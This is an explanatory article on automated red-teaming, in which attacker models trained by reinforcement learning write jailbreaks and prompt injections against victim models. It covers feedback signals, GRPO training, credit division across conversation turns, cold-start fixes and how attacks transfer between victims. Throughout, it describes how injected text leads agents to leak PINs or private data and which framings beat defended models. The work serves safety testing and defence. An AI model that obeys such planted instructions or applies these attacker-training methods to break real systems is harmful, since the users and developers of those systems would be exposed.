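# Red-team attackers that learn from a victim model's feedback, and how far their attacks transfer to other models

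## What does it mean for an attacker to learn from a victim's feedback?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. The term is broad in AI. *STAR* (2024) takes its definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for which red teaming is the systematic testing of AI systems to find dangerous abilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

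People used to do most red-team probing by hand, but now a language model often does it. The model writes an attack, a second model (the victim) responds, a test checks whether the attack worked, and the first model uses the result to write a better attack. Such an attacker can become very good at breaking the model it practises on, but whether it has learned anything about other models is a separate and harder question.

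### Two kinds of attack and three roles

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its policy forbids, for instance by rewording a harmful request or wrapping it in fiction. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) distinguishes direct injections, which a user types into the chat to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, which sit in a web page, an email or a file that the model reads during a task. Indirect injections matter most for agents, which are models that call tools and take actions, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction may send private data to a stranger.

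Every automated attack of this sort involves three parties. The attacker is the model that writes attacks and improves. The victim is the model under attack, which many papers call the target or the defender. The judge decides whether the attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a judge as a function that takes the victim's response and the original request and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a human, another language model, or a program that searches for a string.

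### One round of the loop

In a harmless example task, the victim receives a system message, the type of message with the highest authority. The system message contains a dummy PIN, say 1234, and an instruction not to disclose it. The attacker can write the user message that follows but can't change anything else.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) built a training dataset at OpenAI from tasks of this type. In their loop, the attacker proposes a message, and a tool inserts it into the slot, sends the whole conversation to the victim and passes the reply to the judge. The judge here is a short Python program that can check the reply for the PIN. The tool then returns a pass or a fail, some diagnostics and, optionally, a sample reply. The attacker uses this feedback to revise its message, perhaps switching to another strategy, and tries again until it stops or reaches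 its query limit.

The PIN task suits this purpose because a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their dataset because no simple program can decide whether a reply gives dangerous help, and language-model judges are easier to fool.

In that project the attacker's weights were frozen. It improved within one series of attempts because its earlier failures stayed in its input, but it started the next task with no benefit from the last. Other projects change the attacker itself. In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), the attacker writes a prompt, the victim answers, and a classifier scores the answer for harmfulness. An update to the attacker's weights then makes high-scoring prompts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The trained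 attacker carries its experience from task to task, and possibly from victim to victim.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines this learning precisely for indirect prompt injection. Each case z consists of a user's instruction, outside content that the victim agent will read, and a task the attacker should get the agent to perform. The attacker writes a text p, which goes into the outside content. The reward r(z, p) is 1 if the agent's response fulfils the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. Training searches for the attacker with the highest average r over all cases, which is its success rate with one attempt per case.

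### What the attacker gets to see

Feedback comes in different amounts. Suppose that in the PIN task the victim refuses but lets slip that the first digit is 1.

With success-or-failure feedback, the attacker receives a 0 for any failed attack, even if the victim didn't flatly refuse. Yin and colleagues train their attacker on this signal alone. They assume black-box access, which for them means that the attacker can query the victim but can't see its weights or the numerical scores it uses to choose words.

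A graded score distinguishes a near miss from a flat refusal. For example, a judge for the PIN task could award a quarter of a point for one of the four digits. Yun and colleagues use their classifier's estimate of the probability that the victim's response is toxic. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. Its judge rates harmfulness between 0 and 1, and an attack counts as successful once the rating reaches a threshold.

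The full response gives the attacker even more information. It shows which digit leaked, and often the victim's stated reason for refusing. In one run that Wallace and colleagues reproduce, an attacker worked out a four-digit PIN by narrowing the candidates over a series of queries.

Token probabilities are the most informative of these signals. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities show how close the victim came to a different answer, even when it gives the same refusal as before. Wallace and colleagues' attacker often received them. They too describe its access as black-box, so the term covers rather different amounts of information in different papers.

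What an attacker reads can also differ from what it is rewarded for. In the set-up of He and colleagues, the attacker sees the whole dialogue so far, including the victim's replies, before it writes its next turn, but it is trained on a numerical score that the judge gives the outcome.

### Where the idea came from

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind trained one language model to attack another. The victim was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text judged its replies. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to over 40% in the setting that let the attacker drift furthest from its starting point. But 78% of that attacker's questions contained the word "invisible",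 an example of mode collapse, in which an attacker narrows onto a few kinds of attack.

Perez and colleagues kept their victim model fixed. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) updated both the attacker and the victim over several rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on its earlier successful prompts, the victim answered them, and two reward models (models trained to imitate human ratings) scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the victim on the answers that were both safe and helpful. After four rounds, the victim broke its rules up to 84.7% less often on adversarial test prompts.

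These were research-scale experiments, but in 2026 OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model.

### What the loop takes for granted

The victim's feedback drives the attacker's improvement, but the feedback loop cannot start without three other things. Descriptions of these systems sometimes suggest that the attacker learns from feedback alone.

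The attacker can already write before it receives any feedback. Perez and colleagues started from a large pretrained model so that the attacks would be well-formed language and not strings of odd characters. The starting model can be small. Yin and colleagues used one with 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues used one with 3 billion. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. The attacker also keeps whatever its starting model learned in pretraining about persuasion, computer code or earlier jailbreaks, and none of that knowledge comes from the victim's feedback.

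The attacker also needs goals. Ge and colleagues wrote about 2,400 prompts by hand and used 1,700 of them for training, while He and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from an existing collection. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the goals. Some were harmless, such as getting the victim to urge a user to exercise daily when the user had asked about something else.

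That work also shows why the judge is a separate part of the feedback. A single toxicity classifier can score many jailbreaks, but it is useless for an injection meant to make the victim add a reminder to exercise. Beutel and colleagues therefore generated a criterion along with each goal, asked a language model whether the victim's response met it, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. The victim supplies only text, which becomes feedback once a judge has evaluated it, so the attacker also learns the judge's errors.

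### How it differs from other ways of attacking a model

Human red teamers also send a prompt, watch what happens and try again, but they struggle to produce enough attacks. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a large collection for its day. Ge and colleagues say that manual red teaming usually takes dozens to hundreds of annotators working through several iterations. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its trained attacker, reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of a set of injection scenarios, while people succeeded in 13% of the same set. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still think of scenarios and whole classes of attack that the model misses.

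A fixed list of attacks takes fewer resources than an attacker that learns from feedback, but it becomes less effective over time because developers can train models to resist any attack on it. Yin and colleagues tested six recent models with the standard attack from AgentDyn, a prompt injection benchmark. The attack failed every time on five of them and succeeded in 3.6% of attempts on the sixth.

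Search methods are closer to the learning loop. In these methods, a language model refines an attack over repeated queries but retains nothing afterwards, so each new case needs a full search. A trained attacker does most of its searching once, during training.

Other methods need the victim's weights. The attacker uses them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, and uses the gradients to build a string of characters that pushes the victim towards compliance. Beutel and colleagues treat these attacks as a separate category because the strings rarely look like anything a person would type. They cite strings found on open models that had some success on commercial ones, but Wallace and colleagues list difficulty in transferring to other models among the approach's weaknesses.

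### Measuring success, and success elsewhere

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. ASR@k is the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

ASR@1 and ASR@10 can differ widely for the same attacker. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, the best attacker in Yin and colleagues' study succeeded on 18.3% of single attempts (ASR@1) and at least once in ten attempts on 45.0% of cases (ASR@10). If every case had been equally vulnerable, an 18.3% chance per attempt would have produced at least one success in about 87% of cases (1 − 0.817¹⁰). The actual figure is roughly half that, so the attacker must have succeeded repeatedly on some cases, since it failed all ten attempts on more than half.

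What counts as an "attempt" also varies. He and colleagues count a conversation of up to five turns as one attempt, so their ASR@1 allows the attacker several messages. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless comparisons of success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

Researchers usually use "transfer" to mean trying an attack built on one model on a different one, which can be done in two ways. In replay, they send an attack text found on one victim, unchanged, to another. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trained a prompt-injection attacker, reports that many of the attacker's texts also worked on other models. In attacker reuse, the attacker writes new attacks for the new victim without further training. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) did this by running an attack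 policy learned on Llama-3, an open model from Meta, on a model from Mistral.

Replaying old attack text against a new victim can fail even when reusing the attacker succeeds, because a capable attacker may have tailored that text to the old victim. Success may also depend on whether the reused attacker can query the new victim before settling on an attack. Yin and colleagues' attacker writes from only a description of the case, whereas GPT-Red can test drafts on the model it is attacking and revise them.

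An attacker has overfitted to one victim when its gains on that victim do not appear, or are much smaller, on held-out victims, the models it never trained against. A lower score on a held-out victim is not enough to show overfitting, since that model may just be harder to attack. Results from He and colleagues allow a fairer test, because they compare attackers on the same victim, Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker model reached an ASR@1 of 23.1% without any training, 56.0% after training on gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI), and 79.7% after training on the Llama model itself. Training on gpt-oss-20b therefore produced a little under three fifths of the improvement that training on Llama did, so only part of what the attacker learned was general.

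An attack found on one model may therefore expose a weakness common to many models or a quirk of that one. If the weakness is common, Yin and colleagues point out, an adversary can develop the attack on another model without access to the target. If it is a quirk, fixing it removes only one weakness from one model, and the attack's failure on other models is poor evidence that they are safe.

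## How does a victim's response change the attacker?

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score of a victim's reply is used to update the attacker's weights. Other systems keep the weights fixed and store what they learn elsewhere, such as in the record of one session or a written list of strategies. The difference matters most when the victim changes, because only some of these stores carry over to a new model.

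### What training aims for

Yun and colleagues write the aim of training as one expression:

maximise E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is an attack, and π is the attacker, represented as a probability distribution over possible attacks. r(x) is the judge's average verdict on the victim's replies to x, and E[r(x)] is the average of r(x) over attacks drawn from π. If the judge's verdict is pass or fail, E[r(x)] is the attack success rate.

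The second term penalises the attacker for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the attacker from before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the attacker's own attacks. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the attacker writes more text that the reference model would rarely write. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Yun and colleagues include the penalty to keep the attacks natural and comprehensible.

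This problem has an exact solution:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal attacker takes the reference model's probability for an attack and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the attack's score. Suppose two attacks are equally likely under the reference model and score 0.9 and 0.1. The ideal attacker writes the higher-scoring one about 2.2 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as often when β is 0.2.

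The formula only multiplies the reference probability, so an attack that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however well it would score. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but training can reward an attack only after it appears in a sample.

The victim appears in the formula only through r(x), so if the same attacks succeeded at the same rates against two victims, the same attacker would be ideal for both. If the rates differ, the ideal attacker for one victim uses some attacks too often and others too rarely against the second.

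Yun and colleagues train their attacker directly towards this solution by minimizing the squared difference between the log-probabilities that the attacker and the formula assign to an attack. This difference can be computed for any attack, including one from much earlier in the run, so the attacker can keep learning from stored attacks.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Many other projects use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning models. He and colleagues, *Learning to Inject* and *PISmith* (2026), which trains attackers against models with prompt-injection defences, all start from it. One step goes as follows:

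1. The attacker receives a task and writes a group of different attacks for it.
2. The victim answers each attack, and the judge scores the answers.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the attack's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the attacker's weights so that attacks with a positive advantage become more likely and attacks with a negative advantage become less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
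5. The updated attacker writes a new group.

Say the attacker makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two successes have the same total weight as the six failures (3.46).

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what this rule does when scores are pass or fail. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among eight attempts gets +2.65. With seven successes, each gets only +0.38, while the one failure gets −2.65. The rarer outcome always moves the weights most, so an attacker facing a tough victim learns mainly from its few successes. If all eight attempts fail, the scores have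 no spread and the attacker learns nothing from them. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) leaves such groups out of training.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. This also adjusts for difficulty, since an attack gets credit only for scoring above the average of attempts at the same task.

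The KL penalty in the training objective and clipping both keep the attacker's weights from changing too much after a lucky group of attacks. Clipping limits how much any one attack can contribute to an update. Once a successful attack has become a certain fraction more likely than it was when the attacker wrote it, raising its probability further brings no further gain. A similar limit applies to lowering the probability of failed attacks.

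Mroueh also calculates how the success rate changes over repeated rounds. In an idealised version without clipping, where each round finds the exact optimum, the odds of success after a round are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/(βs)), where s is the standard deviation of the previous round's scores. If an attacker starts with a 25% success rate and β is 2, the rate rises to 51% after one round, falls to 48% after the next and stays there. The drift penalty stops it from climbing to 100%. Mroueh proves that the rate always settles above its starting value if that value is not zero. Real training only approximates this, and the result assumes that the test for success stays the same, which for an attacker means that the victim does not change.

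### Dividing the credit in a conversation

GRPO applies a single number, the advantage, to every word of an attack. This is crude even for one message, and it becomes a serious problem in a conversation. If a five-turn attack succeeds, plain GRPO reinforces all five of the attacker's messages, including any that contributed nothing. When an attack fails, it penalizes a good opening as much as the message that provoked the refusal.

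He and colleagues measured how much the turns differ by removing one exchange at a time (an attacker message and the victim's reply) from finished conversations. They kept the attacker's last message, had the victim answer it again after the shortened conversation, and checked whether the judge rated the new answer as harmful. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the turns were necessary and 52.9% were redundant. In failed attacks, removing a turn made no difference in 94.1% of cases and made the attack succeed in the other 5.9%.

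These shares are rough. A victim can answer the same message differently on a second try, so some turns will end up in the wrong group by chance. Removing turns one at a time also makes two messages that have the same effect both look redundant, even though the attack needs one of them.

The team's training method, TRACE, uses the same test to divide the credit for a successful attack among its turns. A turn gets a larger share the more its removal reduces the harmfulness of the final answer, but the average credit per turn stays the same. Failed attacks need a different rule because removing one turn rarely changes their outcome. TRACE compares each message in a failed attack with messages at the same stage of successful attacks on the same victim. It puts more blame on messages that are unusually harmful or unusually mild for that stage, or that drift from the original request. A message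 that the victim refuses also gets a small separate penalty.

He et al. added these parts one by one and averaged the results over three victims and three sets of harmful requests. Their attacker model had an ASR@1 of 29.0% before training and 72.4% after plain GRPO. Dividing the credit for successes raised it to 77.5%, also dividing the blame for failures raised it to 81.6%, and adding the refusal penalty raised it to 85.0%. Plain GRPO accounts for 43 of the 56 points gained, even though it rewards many turns that did nothing.

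Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, divide the credit among turns without rerunning the victim. Their judge scores the victim's reply after every turn. The algorithm compares each turn's score with the scores at the same turn in the rest of the group, does the same for the total of all later scores, and takes a weighted sum of the two results. A message can therefore earn credit for its immediate and later effects, but not for what came before it. If the victim gives way in the second turn and the attacker's third message is useless, the plain method would still reinforce the third message, but this one does not. However, this method relies more heavily on the judge, whose mistakes can now mislead the attacker at every turn.

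Two versions of the method with different weights reached an average ASR@3 of 98.3% and 97.9%, so the weights seem to matter little. TROJail, an earlier trained attacker, reached 86.2% in the same comparison. It reached only 70.0% in tests by He and colleagues, but those tests used different victims and allowed one attempt per request, whereas Park and colleagues allowed three.

The right division of credit also depends on the victim. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely succeeded after an early refusal. Training on gpt-oss-20b therefore pushes an attacker to open cautiously much more than training on Qwen does. The attacker keeps such habits when the victim changes, whether or not they still help, which fits the partial transfer that He and colleagues found. Yun and colleagues avoid this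 problem by resetting the attacker to its starting weights each time they update the victim.

The number of tasks an attacker trains on also affects what its weights store. *Learning to Inject* trains the attacker on one pair of injection goal and user task at a time, and stops when the attacker succeeds fully or runs out of queries. This is close to a search for one good attack, so there is less reason to expect a general skill from it than from training across hundreds of tasks.

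### Learning within one session

A weight update reduces the victim's reply to a number, even though the text of the reply may show exactly what went wrong. In *Auto-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sort automated attackers by whether they learn from textual feedback or numerical scores. They argue that an attacker that reads text can find a solution in fewer interactions, while one that learns from scores usually has to explore more.

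Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker succeeds more often when it can see the results of its earlier attempts. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model with frozen weights, and the victim belonged to the GPT-5 series. The tasks came from IH-Challenge, the dataset that includes the PIN task. The attacker made either independent attempts or the same number of attempts in sequence, with all earlier results visible. More attempts helped in both conditions, but the sequential attacker succeeded more often for the same number of attempts, especially when that number was large.

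Since the weights did not change, the advantage must have come from what the attacker read during the session. The attacker may have read more than the victim's replies, because the tool that passes queries to the victim can also return token probabilities and comments from judge models. An attacker that sees only the replies might gain less.

The attacker loses what it learned about a victim when the session ends, so it starts on a new victim without useful findings or outdated assumptions. Its skill at probing carries over only if that skill is in its weights. GPT-Red's training encourages this skill by basing the reward only on the final attack. A failed query therefore doesn't lower the reward, and it can raise the reward if it reveals something that improves the final attack.

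Wallace and colleagues also ran a test that helps separate the two kinds of learning. They had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios new to GPT-Red. Both attackers could move freely among the scenarios and carry lessons from one attempt to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Both had the same opportunity to learn during the session, so the difference came from GPT-Red's training, though each attacker had only three runs.

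### Strategies in written form

A written lesson outlasts the session, and any model can read it. *Auto-RT* partly achieves this. One model writes a general strategy without seeing any particular request, and a second model applies the strategy to a request. Only the first model learns. Others can read and reuse its strategies, but the skill of inventing them is in its weights.

Liu and colleagues tested the strategies on harmful requests kept out of training. Against Vicuna 7B, an older open model, the best 100 strategies succeeded 56.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Against Llama 3 8B, the two methods were almost level, at 15.0% and 14.6%. The researchers picked the best 100 by their success on the test requests, which inflates the figures for every method. The strategies carried over to new requests, but they were tested on the same models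 they were written for.

*Genesis* (2025) attacks agents that browse the web and keeps a full library of strategies, stored as text or as short programs that rework an injection. In one test, the library was built from 240 training tasks with one language model and evaluated with a different one. The success rate stayed high in nearly all pairings and was well above the rate without a library.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) changes the attacker but keeps the same victim, GPT-4o-mini. Gemini-2.5-Flash's success rate as an attacker rose from 14% to 52% when it used strategies from the paper's library, so the strategies evidently do not depend on the model that discovered them. The test does not show whether they also work against other victims.

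The text in a library stays the same when the victim changes, but a record of which strategies work best may be out of date. *ASPIRE* (2026) therefore stores general lessons, such as when a strategy is worth trying, separately from concrete tests that suit only one agent. It also adjusts each lesson to what the current search has found, because a lesson from an earlier run may conflict with evidence from the new target. Discarding the memory altogether can weaken the attacker. When *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) ran without its record of successful attack combinations, its success rate fell by 26 percentage points and its costs rose.

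### A bandit that chooses the ingredients

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* uses Mixtral, an ordinary open model, as the attacker that writes attacks on request. A much smaller network learns which attacks to request, while Mixtral itself stays unchanged.

The network draws on 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics that earlier researchers gathered from the internet. Each instruction combines one request with one tactic, so about 670 million are possible, but a run has time to try only 10,000. Choosing among options with unknown rewards is called a bandit problem. The difficulty is balancing options that have worked before against options that might work better.

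In each trial, the system draws a random batch of instructions. For each one, the network estimates the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random value for each instruction from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a width set by the uncertainty, and gives the attacker the instruction with the highest value. An unfamiliar instruction has a wide curve and will sometimes draw a high value, so the system keeps trying unfamiliar ones. Afterwards, the judge's verdict updates the network. The system never reuses an instruction that has worked, but one success raises the network's estimates for similar instructions, because the network receives requests and tactics as numbers that reflect their meaning.

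The network has only about 2,200 weights in its basic form, and it can attack a new victim without retraining. The researchers tested this with two settings, one that favours exploring and one that favours exploiting what already works. The table shows the share of successful attacks.

| Victim and setting | Random choice | Bandit trained on this victim | Bandit trained on the other victim |
|---|---|---|---|
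| Mistral-7B, exploring | 25.2% | 36.3% | 31.2% |
| Mistral-7B, exploiting | 25.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, exploring | 8.8% | 15.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, exploiting | 8.8% | 45.0% | 25.4% |

Transferred bandits achieved between 56% and 119% of the success rate of bandits trained on the victim itself. This comparison favours the transferred bandits because they had finished learning before their first trial, while the success rates of the others are averaged over whole runs, including early trials when they had learned almost nothing. This may explain why one transferred bandit outperformed the one trained on the victim.

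The percentages also include success that random choice would have achieved without the bandit. In the weakest case, the move from Mistral to Llama with the exploiting setting, the bandit kept 46% of its improvement over random choice, so its estimates of what worked on Mistral were only partly right for Llama.

### Learning in the design of the attacking system

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) stores what the attacker learns in computer code. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, writes complete programs for attacking a victim. Each program specifies how to draft attacks, how to use the victim's replies and the judge's scores, and when to try something else. In every generation the model writes several programs, and the one with the highest success rate on a small set of requests joins an archive that the model consults before writing the next generation. The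 system also passes down a record of failed and successful attacks.

After six generations, the best program succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama-2-7B. This success did not come from the victim's feedback alone. The researchers supplied the first two systems in the archive, and when they removed the stronger one, progress stopped after the second generation. The best programs also use techniques from published jailbreak research, which GPT-5 had learned in training.

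Yuan and colleagues then ran programs designed for Llama-2-7B or Qwen3-8B unchanged on commercial models. The success rate was 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and 60% on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Each program queries its current victim, keeps the drafts that score best and recombines them, so it adapts to the new model as it runs. This is a case of attacker reuse, because the same design produces new attacks for each victim. It leaves open whether any text that worked on Llama-2 would also work on GPT-5.1.

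## What happens when every attack fails?

A new attacker may fail at everything it tries on a well-defended victim, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. This problem is known as a cold start. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, so more training does not help if all the later groups fail too.

### How often a group carries a signal

Yin and colleagues call a group of attempts informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. Let s be the attacker's chance of success in one attempt at a given task, and K the number of attempts in a group. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^K, and all K succeed with probability s^K. The group is therefore informative with probability

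1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The average of this expression over the training tasks is the share of groups that can teach the attacker anything. In groups of eight, it works out as follows:

| Chance of success per attempt (s) | Share of groups that are informative |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

The loop stalls at both ends of the table. Almost every group is all failures when the victim is too strong, and all successes when it is too weak. In the second case, the results don't distinguish an excellent attack from one that is barely good enough. *DRIFT* (2026), which studies GRPO in general, calculates that at least 83.2% of groups are informative when the success rate s is between 20% and 80%. Many training runs spend much of their time outside that range. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that 44% of groups in its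 own data had no signal, with groups of eight.

The average over tasks matters because attackers with the same overall success rate can differ in how often their groups are informative. An attacker that succeeds 5% of the time on every task gets an informative group about a third of the time. An attacker that always succeeds on 5% of the tasks and never on the others gets no informative groups.

Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, but they require more queries to the victim model, one for each attempt. If the success rate s is 0.1%, a group needs about 700 attempts to have an even chance of containing at least one success.

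### An easier second victim

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, encountered the cold-start problem when they trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker to write prompt injections. With plain GRPO, the attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, but its success rate stayed near zero against commercial models and models with injection defences. Training on the Llama model first and then switching to a stronger victim did not help, because by then the attacker had overfitted to the Llama model and earned almost no reward from the new victim.

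However, the researchers noticed that an attacker partway through training on the easy model occasionally wrote an attack that also worked on a robust one. To make use of these occasional successes, their method, RL-Hammer, trains the attacker on both models at once. It sends every attack to both, and the reward is the fraction of models on which the attack succeeds.

Suppose all eight attempts fail against the robust victim but four succeed against the easy one. Four attacks score 0.5 and four score 0, so the attacker can learn from the difference. If one attack later beats both victims, it scores 1, and training reinforces it over attacks that beat only the easy victim. RL-Hammer also drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because Wen and colleagues found that even a small penalty noticeably worsened the attacker's results.

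They tested the method on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an injection is placed in one tool's output to make an agent call another tool. Against GPT-4o, the attacker succeeded 0% of the time before training, about 0% after training on Llama alone, and 98% after training on Llama and GPT-4o together. An attacker trained on Llama and GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5, but one trained on all three models succeeded 72% of the time.

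The reward rule also implies a limit to this method. Once the attacker beats the easy victim every time, that victim adds the same half point to every score, and the differences within a group disappear again unless some attack also beats the robust victim. The attacker therefore has to find, by chance, an attack that beats both victims before it starts beating the easy one every time.

### Pressure to keep exploring

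*PISmith* describes a related failure when only a few attacks succeed. Plain GRPO reinforces the wording of those attacks, so the attacker's output becomes more uniform and the attacker is less likely to find anything different. Further training makes the output even more uniform, until the attempts in a group are nearly identical and receive nearly identical scores.

PISmith gives the attacker a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are. The bonus grows when the success rate is low and switches off once the attacker's writing is varied enough, because an unlimited bonus would make it write gibberish. PISmith also gives extra weight to successes while they are rare, because a success reveals a weakness in the victim, whereas a failure shows only that one attempt did not work.

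The researchers tested both changes against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to ignore injected instructions, and averaged ASR@1 over 13 benchmarks. Plain GRPO reached 5%. Adding the extra weight alone raised this to only 9%, adding the entropy bonus alone raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. The extra weight has an effect only when the attacker finds successes, which it rarely did without the bonus. RL-Hammer reached 48% in the same comparison.

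### When there is no success to reinforce

Both methods need the attacker to succeed against the robust victim occasionally. If every attempt fails, PISmith's extra weight multiplies zero and has no effect. Its entropy bonus can still change the attacker, but, as Yin and colleagues point out, training has no successful attack to reinforce.

The same problem occurs outside security. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small language model to find the right path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task it never solved at the start. Its success rate stayed at zero under training methods that reward intermediate steps or encourage varied answers. When the researchers mixed in easier graphs with five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve the hard ones with no change to the training algorithm.

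Other easy graphs did not work. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then guessed. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to read the answer directly from the list of connections. Both strategies solved the easy puzzle but were useless on the hard one, so an easy task helps only if it requires the same skill as the hard task.

Another approach is to bring in information from outside the loop. In *Learning to Inject*, a second language model compares each attempt with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, so the attacker gets a graded reward before its first success. The attacker reached a 21.88% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the defended model above, while standard attack templates failed completely against it.

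That reward reflects the helper model's rating of an attack, not the victim's behaviour, so it can be misleading. Prakash and Buvanesh ran into a similar problem with helper models that could already solve the hard puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time. The helpers supplied a usable score for at least half of the steps, but the model in training still learned nothing. The researchers suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the model they were grading.

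*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) avoids starting reinforcement learning with an attacker that always fails. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first writes example attack tasks, and the attacker learns to imitate them. This method requires a model that can write suitable examples and doesn't refuse to.

### A sequence of harder victims

Yin and colleagues keep the tasks the same and vary the victim. Their attacker trains against one model, then against increasingly robust ones until it reaches the final victim. Ordering training material by difficulty is a common technique called curriculum learning. Self-play, in which the victim trains alongside the attacker, is another way to increase the difficulty.

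The attacker was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained with PISmith at every stage. The tasks came from AgentDyn, which has 560 injection cases built on 60 agent tasks in shopping, daily life and work on the code-sharing site GitHub. The attacker trained only on the 180 GitHub cases but was tested on all 560, so about two thirds of the test cases were new to it. The final victims were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra.

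| Victims in training | Victim in the test | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Luna together (RL-Hammer) | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Terra together (RL-Hammer) | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
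| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Training an attacker on weaker models first does not always prepare it for a stronger one. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano are both much easier to attack than Luna, but starting with GPT-5-nano led to an 87.5% success rate against Luna, while an attacker that started with GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded. Training on GPT-5-nano also prepared the attacker poorly for Terra unless it trained on Luna in between.

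One example in the study suggests why GPT-4o-mini was a bad first victim. The attacker trained on it bluntly ordered the model to abandon the user's task, and robust models learn to reject text that contradicts the user so openly. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano instead presented its own task as part of the user's. The later stages kept this approach but applied less pressure. As with the two-branch graphs, training against the easier opponent rewarded a habit that failed against the harder one.

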